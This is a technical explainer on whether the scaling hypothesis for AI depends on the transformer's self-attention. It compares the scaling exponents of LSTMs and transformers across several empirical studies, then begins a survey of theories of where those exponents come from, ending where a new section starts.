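# Does the scaling hypothesis depend on self-attention, or would other architectures scale as well?

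## What does the scaling hypothesis say about architecture?

The scaling hypothesis is the claim that AI systems become more capable mainly through larger neural networks, more training data and more computing power, without fundamentally new algorithms. A neural network is a long series of simple arithmetic operations with adjustable numbers, called parameters, that start out random. During training, a computer runs examples through the network, measures the error and adjusts every parameter slightly to reduce it. For a language model, the examples are text cut into tokens (words or pieces of words), and the error, called the loss, measures how badly the network predicted each next token.

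Every network also has an architecture, which specifies the operations its layers perform and how the layers connect. Almost all the evidence for scaling comes from one architecture, the transformer, which Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues introduced for machine translation in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017). Its central operation is self-attention, which compares each token with other tokens in the text and gives it a weighted average of their contents. Evidence from one architecture doesn't establish whether others would scale as well. Perhaps almost any sensible network would have improved with size, and the transformer is merely the one that companies paid to enlarge. Or perhaps the improvement depends on self-attention, in which case the scaling hypothesis is partly about one architecture.

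### Versions of the hypothesis

The best-known statement of the idea is an essay by the pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen, *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), which followed OpenAI's announcement of the language model GPT-3. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, 117 times as many as its predecessor. OpenAI had trained it only to predict the next token, yet it could learn new tasks from a few examples in its prompt. Its loss was still on the predicted curve, although Gwern had suspected that returns were already weakening and that growth beyond 100 billion parameters might be hard to justify.

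The strong form of the scaling hypothesis, as Gwern stated it, is that ever more sophisticated behaviour will emerge from ever larger networks "once we find a scalable architecture like self-attention or convolutions". Self-attention is one of two examples here, and convolution is a very different operation. It slides a small window of weights along its input, so that each output depends on a neighbourhood, and networks built from convolutions dominated image recognition for years. When Rohin Shah of DeepMind summarised the essay for the Alignment Newsletter in July 2021, he left out both examples and specified only a scalable architecture that engineers can apply fairly uniformly.

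If an architecture counts as scalable only after someone has scaled it successfully, an architecture's failure can never count against the scaling hypothesis, because any design that stalls is classed as not scalable. Testing the hypothesis requires a definition of "scalable" that doesn't depend on the outcome of scaling.

Gwern later makes a more definite claim: recurrent networks, the older designs that read text one token at a time, probably would have worked too, and the transformer's advantage seems to be mostly efficiency. The support for this is thin. In a footnote, Gwern cites papers that show mathematical resemblances between transformers and older networks, and infers from the form of the equations that transformers are easier to train on current hardware but have no new inherent capability. Gwern cites no recurrent network trained on text at anything like GPT-3's scale, and concedes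 that a large one would cost much more to train and be harder to spread over many machines. The essay's examples of successful scaling without self-attention include convolutional image classifiers and a recurrent network that controlled a robot hand. These are good evidence that size helps other designs on other tasks, but they don't show whether it helps them as quickly as it helps transformers, or whether it does so on text.

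Two years later, in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* (2022), Gwern went further and wrote that architecture "all washes out at scale", so one might as well use whatever is simplest and suits the hardware. Researchers were making progress with multilayer perceptrons, plain stacks of layers in which every unit takes input from every unit of the layer before, and it seemed they might remove attention altogether. Gwern later added a note that the idea is "still plausible" and that researchers use attention more sparingly than before, but that the perceptron designs "have remained distinctly inferior and not used in practice".

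Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has held a similar view since 2017, when he wrote it up as "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis". He restated it to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* (2026). He said that only about seven things matter much: raw compute, the quantity of data, its quality and breadth, the length of training, an objective that can keep scaling, and two items to do with numerical stability. Architecture is not on the list. The stability items come closest, since they concern techniques that stop numbers from blowing up or dying away as they pass through many layers. They also suggest the missing criterion for "scalable", which is that signals can travel through the architecture, forwards and backwards, without either problem. If that is right, many designs qualify. But Amodei's own experience is limited evidence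 for it. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025), he described the transformer as the architecture "that all of today's models use", so the steady returns he has watched at the frontier over the years have come largely from transformers.

There is also a weaker version, which hardly depends on architecture at all. Take a task that no system has solved, enlarge the network and the data, tune settings such as the learning rate without inventing a new algorithm, and performance will improve. This is difficult to dispute. It requires only that engineers can add capacity in some useful way, and the likely exceptions are odd cases such as a network with a single layer that they keep making wider. (Gwern uses the phrase "weak scaling hypothesis" for something else, namely a view he attributes to DeepMind, on which researchers must invent the parts of a mind one by one although each part will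 scale once they have it.)

The weak version doesn't specify how much performance improves, so it doesn't imply that scaling will produce powerful AI. That conclusion also requires a task whose solution would amount to general intelligence, plentiful data for that task, and an architecture that is easy to enlarge and would solve the task with a practical amount of time and money. Text prediction is the obvious candidate for the task. Architecture matters only for the last condition, because it affects where performance starts and how fast it improves. People who reason this way tend to think the choice of task matters far more than the choice of network. They expect recurrent networks to show the same pattern of improvement as transformers, but at a worse absolute level.

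Some of the replies accept the pattern but dispute its importance, because two systems with equal loss may still generalise differently or differ in how safe they are. Others point out that an architecture scales together with its training recipe, so a design may fail under one recipe and succeed under another. A sharper objection is that recurrent networks may have been gaining too little from extra compute by the late 2010s. If so, nobody would have paid for a recurrent GPT-3, and without transformers the scaling hypothesis would have looked like another idea that had stopped producing results. This can't be tested, and researchers would presumably have kept looking for ways to use attention. It was already in wide use by 2017, nearly always as an addition to a recurrent network, as Vaswani and colleagues noted at the time. The argument depends on what exactly self-attention changed, which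 requires looking at how the transformer works.

### How a transformer layer works

A transformer represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers. In the base model of Vaswani and colleagues, each vector had 512 entries. Self-attention does not by itself account for the order of tokens, so the network adds a second vector to each token's vector to encode its position. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each with two stages.

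The first stage is self-attention. The layer multiplies each token's vector by three learned matrices and so obtains three new vectors, the query, the key and the value. The query works like a search term, the key like a label to match against it, and the value holds the content. To update one token, the layer takes that token's query and computes its dot product with the key of every token it may draw on, which gives one score per token. It divides the scores by the square root of the key's length $d_k$, because long vectors produce large scores that make training stall. A function called softmax then exponentiates the scores and divides each by the total, which leaves positive weights that add up to one. Scores of 2, 0 and 0, for instance, become weights of about 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11. The output is the average of the values under those weights. With the queries, keys and values of all tokens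 stacked into matrices $Q$, $K$ and $V$, the whole operation is

$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{\mathsf T}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

In a model that predicts text, a mask sets the weights of all later tokens to zero, since otherwise the network could use the very token it is supposed to predict. Each layer runs several attention operations in parallel, called heads, each with its own matrices, and joins their results. The original base Transformer had eight heads per layer.

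The second stage is a small feed-forward network that processes each position separately. It expands that position's vector (from 512 entries to 2,048 in the base model), replaces negative numbers with zero and shrinks the result back to the original length. Each stage adds its output to its input, so a layer can adjust the vectors without rebuilding them from scratch.

In a transformer, information moves between tokens only in the attention stage, but most of the parameters are in the feed-forward part. A standard layer of width $d$ has about $12d^2$ parameters, with $4d^2$ in attention and $8d^2$ in the feed-forward part (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, 2020). A designer can therefore replace self-attention with another way of mixing tokens and keep two thirds of the layer's parameters. Many alternatives to the transformer are swaps of this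 kind.

A recurrent network reads text in order and mixes tokens through a memory called the hidden state, a fixed-size vector that it recomputes at each step from the previous state and the new token. The long short-term memory network (LSTM), the standard recurrent design before 2017, adds learned gates that control what the state keeps and discards. Information from the start of a document can be used later only if it fits into the state and survives every update in between. A transformer instead keeps the keys and values of all earlier tokens and can access any of them directly.

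Vaswani and colleagues compared types of layer by how the computation each needs grows with the length of the text, $n$, and the width of the vectors, $d$. For convolutions, the computation also depends on the size of the window, $k$.

| Layer | Operations per layer | Steps that must run in sequence | Longest path between two tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-attention | $n^2 \cdot d$ | constant | constant |
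| Recurrent | $n \cdot d^2$ | $n$ | $n$ |
| Convolutional | $k \cdot n \cdot d^2$ | constant | $\log_k n$ |

The column on sequence matters most for training speed. According to the textbook *Machine Learning* (2025), computing the attention weights involves no sequential processing, so a graphics processor can work on every position of a training text at once. A conventional recurrent network must finish each step before it begins the next. The path column matters for learning, because it is harder for a network to learn that two words are related if a signal must pass through a thousand updates to link them. However, the computation in self-attention grows with the square of the text's length. Self-attention takes less computation than recurrence only while the text is shorter than the vectors are wide, which was usually true of single sentences in translation but is rarely true of whole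 books.

These advantages are real, but they concern speed and access. We need the scaling laws to determine how fast the loss falls as a network grows.

### The power law

Three quantities describe the size of a training run: the number of parameters $N$, the number of training tokens $D$, and the compute $C$, meaning the total count of arithmetic operations. For a dense network, one that uses all its parameters on every token, Kaplan and colleagues derived a simple relation between them. Each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition as a token passes through the network, which makes $2N$ operations. The backward pass, which works out how to adjust the parameters, costs about twice as much again. The total is $6N$ per token, and so

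$$C \approx 6ND$$

Chinchilla, the model that DeepMind trained for *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, which by the formula $6ND$ took about $5.9 \times 10^{23}$ operations. The formula leaves out the work of comparing tokens with one another. Kaplan and colleagues could ignore that work because it is small when the network's width is well above a twelfth of the context length, or 85 for their contexts of 1,024 tokens. For a context of a million tokens, that threshold rises to about 83,000. On very long texts, $6ND$ therefore seriously underestimates the compute that full attention needs, and a comparison that relies on it will unfairly favor the transformer.

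The basic scaling law relates loss to compute:

$$L = L_0 + a \cdot C^{-\alpha}$$

$L_0$ is the irreducible loss, which remains because text is never fully predictable. The second term is the reducible loss, which a better model could remove. The scaling exponent $\alpha$ sets how fast the reducible loss falls, and the scaling coefficient $a$ sets its starting level. On a log-log plot, the reducible loss is a straight line with slope $-\alpha$, and changing $a$ moves the line up or down without changing its slope. The exponents are small, so reducing the loss takes much more compute. With $\alpha = 0.10$, ten times the compute removes about a fifth of the reducible loss, and halving it takes roughly a thousand times the compute.

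The law describes the best that a design can do at each level of compute. *Amortizing Scaling Law Construction Costs* (2026) fits it in just this way, to the lowest loss among all the runs at each budget. To find that lowest loss one has to divide the budget well between parameters and data, and researchers use a fuller formula for the purpose. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the version fitted to more than 400 models in the Chinchilla work, where $E$ plays the part of $L_0$:

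$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{406.4}{N^{0.34}} + \frac{410.7}{D^{0.28}}$$

If we minimise this at each value of $C = 6ND$, the best $N$ grows as $C^{0.45}$ and the best $D$ as $C^{0.55}$. Both fractions then shrink as about $C^{-0.15}$, which is the one-variable law again.

Kaplan and colleagues had reported an exponent of 0.050 for compute, a third of that figure, for the same kind of network. Much of the difference comes from the formulas. Kaplan and colleagues fitted a power law to the whole loss, with no constant term, although they acknowledged that the curve must flatten before it reaches zero. The Chinchilla formula subtracts a constant first and fits the remainder. The training recipes also differed. Kaplan and colleagues advised using most of any extra compute for larger networks, while the Chinchilla work found that the compute used for an earlier DeepMind model, Gopher, would have been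 better used on a network a quarter of the size with four times the tokens. Exponents from different papers are therefore not directly comparable, and a gap between two architectures means little unless the same people fitted the same formula to both, on the same data, with the best split of compute between network size and tokens for each design.

Kaplan and colleagues also reported that a transformer's width and depth hardly affect its loss, unless the proportions are extreme. They found this by comparing transformers of different shapes, all of which contain self-attention, so it doesn't show that architecture is irrelevant, as people sometimes conclude. The same paper treats LSTMs separately.

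### Three meanings of "requires"

Someone who thinks scaling requires self-attention may believe that other designs eventually stop improving. The curves for those designs would flatten at a higher loss than the transformer's, as though their $L_0$ were higher, and a larger budget would no longer help. This could happen if a design could not use some kind of information in the text, however large it became.

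Or the person may believe that other architectures keep improving, but with a worse exponent. On logarithmic axes, both lines keep falling but spread apart. The compute multiplier, which is how many times more training compute one architecture needs than another to reach the same loss, then grows without limit as compute increases. Theorists disagree about whether architecture can change the exponent or whether the data determine it.

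The mildest belief is that other designs have the same exponent as self-attention but a larger coefficient, so the lines run parallel. If self-attention has coefficient $a$ and another design has coefficient $b$, the other design needs $(b/a)^{1/\alpha}$ times as much compute to reach the same loss, at every scale. Since $1/\alpha$ is large, small differences in loss correspond to large differences in compute. With $\alpha = 0.10$, a reducible loss only 10 percent higher corresponds to about 2.6 times the compute. That is a strong reason for a company to prefer the better design, but the disadvantage does not grow with scale, and faster hardware or better tuning might cancel it. Self-attention is necessary at large scale only if other designs plateau or have a worse exponent.

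A design with a worse exponent falls further behind as compute grows. Suppose two designs have the same $L_0$ and start with the same loss at the same compute, but one has an exponent of 0.10 and the other 0.09. If the weaker design's compute grows by a factor of $x$, its reducible loss falls to $x^{-0.09}$ of the starting value. The stronger design reaches the same loss when its compute grows by a factor of $y$, where $y^{-0.10} = x^{-0.09}$, so $y = x^{0.9}$. The multiplier, which would stay at one if the exponents were equal, is $x/y = x^{0.1}$. After the weaker design's compute has grown a millionfold, the stronger design needs about 250,000 times its original compute to match it, so the multiplier is about four.

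The table sets this case beside one where the exponents are equal but the weaker design starts out needing twice the compute.

| Growth in the weaker design's compute | Multiplier with exponents 0.10 and 0.09, starting level | Multiplier with equal exponents, starting at two |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 1.3 | 2 |
| 1,000 times | 2.0 | 2 |
| 1 million times | 4.0 | 2 |
| 1 billion times | 7.9 | 2 |

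The fixed handicap is larger for the first thousandfold of growth, so ranking the designs on small models would favor the wrong one for the long run. The ratio of the exponents matters more here than the difference between them. With exponents of 0.05 and 0.04, the difference is again 0.01, but the multiplier grows as $x^{0.2}$ and reaches sixteen after a millionfold rise.

Whether a factor of four makes the better design "necessary" depends partly on the overall pace of improvement. Amodei wrote in January 2025 that frontier companies regularly find improvements worth a multiplier of about 1.2, sometimes 2 and rarely 10. Changes to the architecture are one source of these among several. He guessed that together they amount to a factor of about four a year. By that estimate, the weaker design in the example would be a year behind after a millionfold scale-up. That delay would be ruinous in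 a commercial race, but it would hardly count against the idea that scale is what produces capability.

The same arithmetic shows why the question is hard to settle by experiment. Over a tenfold range of compute, an exponent gap of 0.01 changes reducible loss by only about 2 percent. Kaplan and colleagues found that changing only a transformer's shape moved total loss by a few percent, so one poorly chosen setting could hide or imitate the effect. Extrapolating from exponents measured on small models can also mislead. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) tested the Chinchilla formula on runs larger than those used to fit it, and the formula's predictions got worse as the gap in compute widened.

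## Did transformers scale better than LSTMs?

The LSTM is the obvious architecture to compare with the transformer because it was the transformer's predecessor. Several groups have measured how both improve with scale, but they disagree about whether the two have the same scaling exponent.

An LSTM layer carries a vector called the cell from one token to the next. At token $t$ it computes the new cell $c_t$ from the old one:

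$$c_t = f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot z_t$$

Here $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry, $z_t$ is new content, and $f_t$ and $i_t$ are gates, which are vectors of numbers between 0 and 1. The forget gate $f_t$ sets how much of each old entry survives, and the input gate $i_t$ sets how much new content goes in. A third gate sets how much of the cell the layer passes on as output. The layer computes the gates and the new content from the current token and its previous output. An entry whose forget gate stays at 0.99 keeps about 37 percent of its value after 100 tokens, while one whose gate stays at 0.9 keeps almost nothing.

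### Early tokens and late tokens

Kaplan and colleagues trained LSTMs and transformers on the same web text, with the same context of 1,024 tokens, and compared them at equal numbers of parameters. The LSTMs predicted tokens near the start of the context as well as the transformers did, but they did worse on later tokens. A transformer's loss keeps falling along the context, roughly as a power law in the token's position. It falls faster in larger models, so a large transformer gains more than a small one from the same earlier text. In practice, a recurrent network usually retains little from more than a few hundred tokens back, although its memory has no fixed limit in theory.

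The LSTM's disadvantage depends on the length of the test texts, so a comparison on short sentences could miss it. Kaplan and colleagues gave no exponent for the LSTMs, so readers can interpret the plots as showing either a worse coefficient or a widening gap. They also cautioned that they might not have tuned some setting that matters for scaling. That worry is greater for the LSTMs, which were a side comparison in a paper about transformers.

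### Evidence for a shared exponent

The case for equal exponents began at Baidu with *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (Hestness, Narang et al., 2017), which measured how error falls as the training set grows. For each amount of data, Hestness and colleagues searched for the best model size, then fitted a power law to the best models' errors. On word prediction, they compared LSTMs of two and four layers with recurrent highway networks, which put each token through several processing steps before moving on to the next. All three had a data exponent of about 0.066, to within 1 percent. The four-layer LSTM was about 1.5 percent worse than the two-layer one, and more data did not change the gap. Two speech recognisers with quite different designs also shared an exponent, 0.299. Hestness and colleagues concluded that a better architecture shifts the curve down without making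 it steeper.

None of these models was a transformer, and every language and speech model in the study was recurrent. Models with the same exponent for data can also have different exponents for compute. The best size for the two-layer LSTM grew as the 0.69 power of the data, while the best size for the four-layer LSTM grew faster, as the 0.78 power. If compute is proportional to parameters times data, these measurements imply compute exponents of about 0.039 for the two-layer LSTM and 0.037 for the four-layer one. The difference is small, but it doesn't appear in a plot of loss against data.

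Bansal, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022), in *Data Scaling Laws in NMT*, brought transformers into the comparison, for machine translation. They trained English-to-German models of about 300 million parameters on between 1 million and 512 million sentence pairs. One model was a transformer throughout. Another was a hybrid that used a transformer to encode the source sentence and an LSTM to produce the translation. The third was a decoder-only transformer, the type used in GPT models. To each they fitted

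$$L = a\left(\frac{1}{D} + K\right)^{p}$$

where $D$ is the number of sentence pairs in millions and $K$ reflects the limited size of the model. While data are scarce, $1/D$ dominates and the formula reduces to an ordinary power law with exponent $p$. A single value, $p = 0.285$, fitted all three designs, so a worse design needs only a fixed factor of extra data, which the published coefficients put at about 1.08 for the LSTM hybrid.

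Bansal and colleagues' result is weaker support for a universal exponent than it looks. They fitted one shared exponent and found that it described the data well, which is an easier test to pass than fitting each architecture separately and getting the same exponent. The hybrid model also kept self-attention in its encoder. The sentence pairs were short, averaging about 54 tokens in the largest dataset, so the test hardly covered the long contexts where Kaplan and colleagues saw LSTMs fall behind. Bansal and colleagues note in a footnote that the finding may not hold for very different classes of architecture.

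Their constants $K$ also differ. With unlimited data, when only model size matters, the hybrid's fitted loss is about 12 percent higher than that of the full encoder-decoder transformer. But the decoder-only transformer's loss is just as high, so the gap isn't evidence against recurrence in particular. Changing the data did clearly lower the exponent, to about 0.2, when Bansal and colleagues trained on source sentences that another model had produced by translating backwards from German.

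### Evidence for a steeper slope

In speech, the transformer had the better scaling exponent. In *Scaling Laws for Acoustic Models*, Droppo and Elibol (2021) trained networks at Amazon to predict upcoming sound from preceding sound, using 23,000 hours of voice commands and queries recorded in homes. The networks differed only in the middle part, which was a stack of either LSTM or transformer layers. They first looked for good proportions for each design and settled on 256 units of width per layer for the LSTM and 64 for the transformer. Then they found the lowest loss each design reached at each level of compute.

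The exponent was 0.167 for the LSTM and 0.197 for the transformer. To halve its reducible loss, the LSTM needed about 64 times the compute and the transformer about 34 times. The same irreducible loss fitted both curves, so there was no sign that the LSTM's loss would level off higher than the transformer's. At small sizes the LSTM did better. With these exponents, the ratio of LSTM compute to transformer compute at equal loss grows as the 0.15 power of the LSTM's compute, so it becomes about eight times larger after a millionfold increase. Audio sequences are also much longer than Bansal and colleagues' sentences. At 100 frames a second, a three-second command is 300 steps long.

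For text, the most detailed comparison is in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* by Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025, substantially revised in 2026). Ho and colleagues (2024) had estimated that better algorithms made language model training 22,000 times more compute-efficient between 2012 and 2023. But when Gundlach and colleagues tested the main innovations on a small transformer, together they explained less than a factor of ten. Published estimates for innovations they couldn't test added less than another factor of ten. They suspected that some improvements are worth more at larger scale.

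To find out, they scaled three designs on C4, a public collection of web text:

- a modern transformer, from 1.6 million to 29 million parameters
- a "retro" transformer, with the activation function, normalisation, position encoding and learning-rate schedule of the early models
- an LSTM with a single layer, from 1.6 million to 20.5 million parameters, based on a strong recipe from 2017

The best learning rate depends on a model's size and design, so they tuned it separately for each design. They tried eight learning rates in short runs at each of eleven widths, estimated the best rate at each width, and fitted a curve to those estimates to set the rate for every full run. They then subtracted an irreducible loss of 1.9 from the lowest loss at each level of compute, from $10^{16}$ operations upwards, and fitted a power law to the remainder.

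The modern transformer's scaling exponent was 0.093, and the LSTM's was 0.067. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a reducible loss of 3.4, and 29 times as much to reach 2.5. The exponents imply that this multiple nearly doubles with every tenfold increase in the LSTM's compute. The retro transformer's exponent was 0.089, and its four older components together increased the compute it needed by a factor of only 1.33. Switching from the LSTM to the transformer therefore changed the slope of the scaling curve much more than the refinements since 2017 did.

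Gundlach and colleagues then extended the lines to larger compute budgets and got a multiplier of about 77 at 2017 budgets. Ho and colleagues had estimated 60, and Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* gives 10 to 50 at large scale. At $1.3 \times 10^{22}$ operations, their figure for 2023, the multiplier for moving from LSTMs to early transformers is 352. This assumes that developers divided compute between parameters and data as Kaplan and colleagues had advised. The later switch to the Chinchilla split adds a factor of 3.7, and smaller improvements bring the total to 3,360. That is still 6.5 times smaller than the estimate of 22,000, but much closer to it than the small experiments came.

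| Study | Task | Quantity increased | Exponent with LSTM layers | Exponent of transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hestness and colleagues | Word prediction | Data | 0.066 | Not tested |
| Bansal and colleagues | Translation | Data | 0.285 (shared fit) | 0.285 (shared fit) |
| Droppo and Elibol | Speech | Compute | 0.167 | 0.197 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Web text | Compute | 0.067 | 0.093 |

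All four studies could be right, because the ones that found no difference increased the data and the ones that found a difference increased compute. An LSTM might learn from additional examples at the same rate as a transformer but need its parameter count to grow faster to do so. That would leave the data exponent unchanged and lower the compute exponent, as with Hestness and colleagues' four-layer LSTM. No one has tested this explanation by measuring both exponents for both architectures on the same long texts.

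### Weak points in the LSTM result

The factor of 352 comes from a very long extrapolation. The largest runs used somewhat more than $10^{17}$ operations by the formula $6ND$, and the 2023 budget is roughly a hundred thousand times larger. Gundlach and colleagues recalculated the total gain of 3,360 with the gap between the LSTM and transformer exponents 25 percent narrower or wider than they measured. The total ranged from 485 to 35,860 when they held the loss at $10^{16}$ operations fixed, and from 17 to 2.16 million when they held the fitted coefficient fixed. The two scale-dependent changes still made up most of the gain in both cases, so the direction of the result is much more reliable than its size.

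The uncertainty on each fitted exponent is at most 0.001. A bigger concern is that these LSTMs may not have been as good as LSTMs can be. The 2017 recipe used dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training. When Gundlach and colleagues removed it, the loss of one small LSTM fell from 6.5 to 5.9. They found very little published work on how to scale LSTMs, whereas researchers have spent years working out how to scale transformers. They acknowledge that some untried combination of settings could narrow the gap or even change the slope. They also left out later variants such as xLSTM because they wanted a baseline from before the transformer.

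Another possible problem is that most of the largest LSTM's parameters are in its table of token vectors. The vocabulary has 50,257 tokens, each with its own vector, so at a width of 384 units the table takes up 19.3 million of the model's 20.5 million parameters. The recurrent layer has only about 1.2 million. As the LSTM grew, most of the extra compute therefore went into scoring possible next tokens. The largest transformer has 16 layers and more than half of its parameters outside the table, so the comparison is partly between a network that gets deeper and one that stays a single layer.

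Gundlach and colleagues also tried a two-layer LSTM, but it was worse at every size and had a lower exponent, which suggests that adding depth alone wouldn't have fixed the design. Droppo and Elibol's LSTMs had normalisation in each layer and, after the first layer, shortcuts that add a layer's input to its output, as transformers do. Their exponent was 85 percent of the transformer's, compared with 72 percent in Gundlach and colleagues' study. The tasks are too different for this to prove much, but it fits the idea that a better-built LSTM would scale more like a transformer.

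The comparison also handled context oddly. The LSTM's training signal travelled back only 32 tokens, so the network had no direct way to learn to keep information for longer, while the transformer could attend across 128 tokens. Even 128 tokens is short, so the comparison left out the long contexts where Kaplan and colleagues found the LSTM weakest. A test on longer texts might well show a larger gap.

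The choice of 1.9 for the irreducible loss is the least worrying assumption, because values from 1.6 to 2.2 barely changed the exponents. However, the two thresholds correspond to total losses of 5.3 and 4.4, more than double the assumed irreducible loss. These losses are too high to show whether LSTMs would level off slightly above the transformer's irreducible loss, so the experiment provides evidence about the exponents but very little about where the loss levels off.

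Self-attention was only one of the differences between the two designs. The transformer also had feed-forward stages, shortcuts and many layers, and the experiment doesn't show which of these differences produced the steeper slope. Stanić, Ashley and colleagues (2023), in *The Languini Kitchen*, isolated attention better by replacing only the attention stage of a transformer modelled on GPT-2 with a simplified LSTM. Its gates depend only on the current token, not on the layer's previous output, so a graphics card can process blocks of tokens at once. On one card, this raised a small model's speed from about 1,500 tokens a second to about 11,000, still only a fifth of the transformer's speed.

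Stanić and colleagues trained transformers and LSTMs on books for equal amounts of computing time, from 6 to 96 hours on a reference GPU. The transformers did better at every budget, but the LSTMs improved faster as the budget grew. If both trends continued, the LSTMs would catch up at about 50,000 hours.

The crossing point is unreliable because it lies 500 times beyond the longest run and is extrapolated from five budgets that span a factor of 16. Training hours depend on the hardware and software as well as the architecture, and the transformer ran without a faster implementation of attention that proved unstable on that card. Still, the recurrent version kept the rest of the transformer and showed no sign of a worse slope, which is evidence against blaming the LSTM's poor exponent on its lack of self-attention. The texts in this test were 512 tokens long, so very short contexts can't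 explain the difference between this result and the LSTM's either.

### Small experiments and the choice of baseline

If Gundlach and colleagues are right about the slopes, a researcher who compared the LSTM and the modern transformer at roughly $10^{13}$ operations would have seen no reason to switch, because the fitted lines meet there. That is about a thousandth of the smallest budget in the fit. A researcher who worked with the smallest of Droppo and Elibol's speech models would have preferred the LSTM. These results conflict with Hestness and colleagues' suggestion that researchers could explore architectures on small datasets and then scale up the winner. That approach is sound only if all candidates share an exponent. Otherwise, researchers may reject a design that would have done better with more compute.

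Testing at several sizes helps if the difference in slope is large. Each tenfold increase in compute changes the ratio of the LSTM's reducible loss to the modern transformer's by about 6 percent, which careful experiments can detect. For the retro and modern transformers, the change is only about 1 percent. At these losses that is around 0.03, barely more than the 0.02 difference that Kaplan and colleagues estimated between runs with different random starting points. Yet if this small difference in slope were real, a 100,000-fold increase in compute would multiply the gap in compute efficiency by about 1.6.

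When a gain grows with scale, measured progress also depends on which model is used as the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a series of mixture-of-experts transformers, in which each token passes through only a few of many parallel sub-networks. They assume that this design is twice as efficient as an ordinary transformer at every scale, and that compute budgets grow about fourfold a year. The series shows no progress after the initial doubling when compared with an ordinary transformer, but it appears to become 63 percent more efficient every year when compared with an LSTM, even though the design hasn't changed. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) describes how an analyst who keeps an old baseline mistakes one improvement, whose benefit grows with compute, for a steady stream of separate inventions.

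By these estimates, the transformer made compute about eight times as effective at the scale of a small experiment and several hundred times as effective at the scale of 2023. Most of that gain appeared only because companies kept buying more compute, but the same compute would have achieved much less with the LSTMs in this experiment. This makes it hard to divide the credit between compute and architecture when assessing the scaling hypothesis.

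## Does architecture change the exponent or only the coefficient?

An experiment can show that two architectures have different exponents, as some of the LSTM studies did, without showing which feature of the network is responsible. A theory that derives the exponent is more informative because it shows which properties of the data, the training or the network the derivation relies on. Theorists disagree about what sets the exponent. Some derive it from the data alone, in which case architecture would affect only the coefficient. Others derive it from features that nearly all large language models share, whatever text they learn from. In a third group of theories, the exponent depends on both data and architecture.

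### Exponents from the data

The usual explanation is that the loss follows a power law because the data do. In the data-manifold account of Utkarsh Sharma and Jared Kaplan, inputs lie near a curved surface with far fewer dimensions than the raw data. Suppose the surface has $d$ dimensions and a network with $N$ parameters divides it into about $N$ patches, with a simple approximation on each. Each patch's width then shrinks as $N^{-1/d}$. The error is a power of that width, so the exponent is proportional to $1/d$. Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov object in *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) that sequences of separate tokens have no obvious surface of this kind.

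The quantization model of Eric Michaud and colleagues avoids that problem by treating knowledge as a long list of separate skills, which networks learn in order of how often they are useful. If the $k$-th skill is useful with a frequency proportional to $k^{-(1+a)}$, a network that has learned the first $n$ skills still makes errors on the others, and the total frequency of those unlearned skills falls as $n^{-a}$. A better architecture might fit more skills into each parameter, but the exponent would still depend on how quickly the frequencies fall from common skills to rare ones.

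Neither account predicts a number for real text unless someone measures the relevant property of the text. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, did so for the data exponent, which describes how the loss falls with more text when neither model size nor compute is the limit. The derivation has four steps:

1. Measure how much context helps. Let $H_n$ be the uncertainty about the next token that remains after seeing the previous $n$ tokens. It falls towards a limit $H_\infty$, and the difference shrinks as $n^{-\gamma}$.
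2. Measure how strongly tokens $n$ positions apart are correlated. The correlation shrinks as $n^{-\beta}$.
3. Work out which correlations a finite dataset can reveal. In a text of $D$ tokens, random noise in the measured correlations has a size of about $D^{-1/2}$. A correlation at distance $n$ is detectable only if $n^{-\beta}$ exceeds the noise, so the greatest usable distance, the horizon, grows as $D^{1/(2\beta)}$.
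4. Assume that the network quickly learns to use everything within the horizon. The remaining reducible loss is then the uncertainty that only more distant tokens could remove.

Putting the horizon from step 3 into the formula from step 1 gives

$$L - H_\infty \propto \left(D^{1/(2\beta)}\right)^{-\gamma} = D^{-\gamma/(2\beta)}$$

Cagnetta and colleagues measured $\gamma = 0.325$ and $\beta = 0.88$ for TinyStories, a collection of simple stories written by GPT models. These values give an exponent of 0.185, and at that $\beta$, doubling the horizon takes about 3.4 times as much text. For WikiText, a set of Wikipedia articles, they measured $\gamma = 0.265$ and $\beta = 0.94$, which give an exponent of 0.141. The losses of transformers trained from scratch on the two collections fell at close to the predicted rates, although the formula had not been fitted to those rates.

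The tests covered horizons of only a few tens of tokens. In WikiText, the slope of the correlations changes beyond about 32 tokens, so the exponent might also change once the dataset is large enough for the horizon to reach that distance.

Whether the assumption in step 4 holds depends on the architecture. Cagnetta and colleagues expect it to fail for shallow networks and for models that only count word sequences, because the number of possible contexts grows too fast with context length. They suggest that a broad class of deep networks, perhaps including convolutional and state-space models, might satisfy it and so share the same exponent but have different coefficients. They trained Mamba, a state-space model without attention, but only to check their estimate of $\gamma$. Nobody has yet compared Mamba's own data exponent with the formula.

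By the same reasoning, if a network can't use tokens beyond some distance, its loss should follow the common power law until the horizon reaches that distance and then level off. Cagnetta and colleagues expect this of transformers with a short context window, and it should apply equally to a recurrent network that doesn't retain information from distant tokens. A comparison on a small dataset wouldn't show this plateau, because the horizon would still be shorter than the distance over which the network can use tokens.

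### A language that favours convolution

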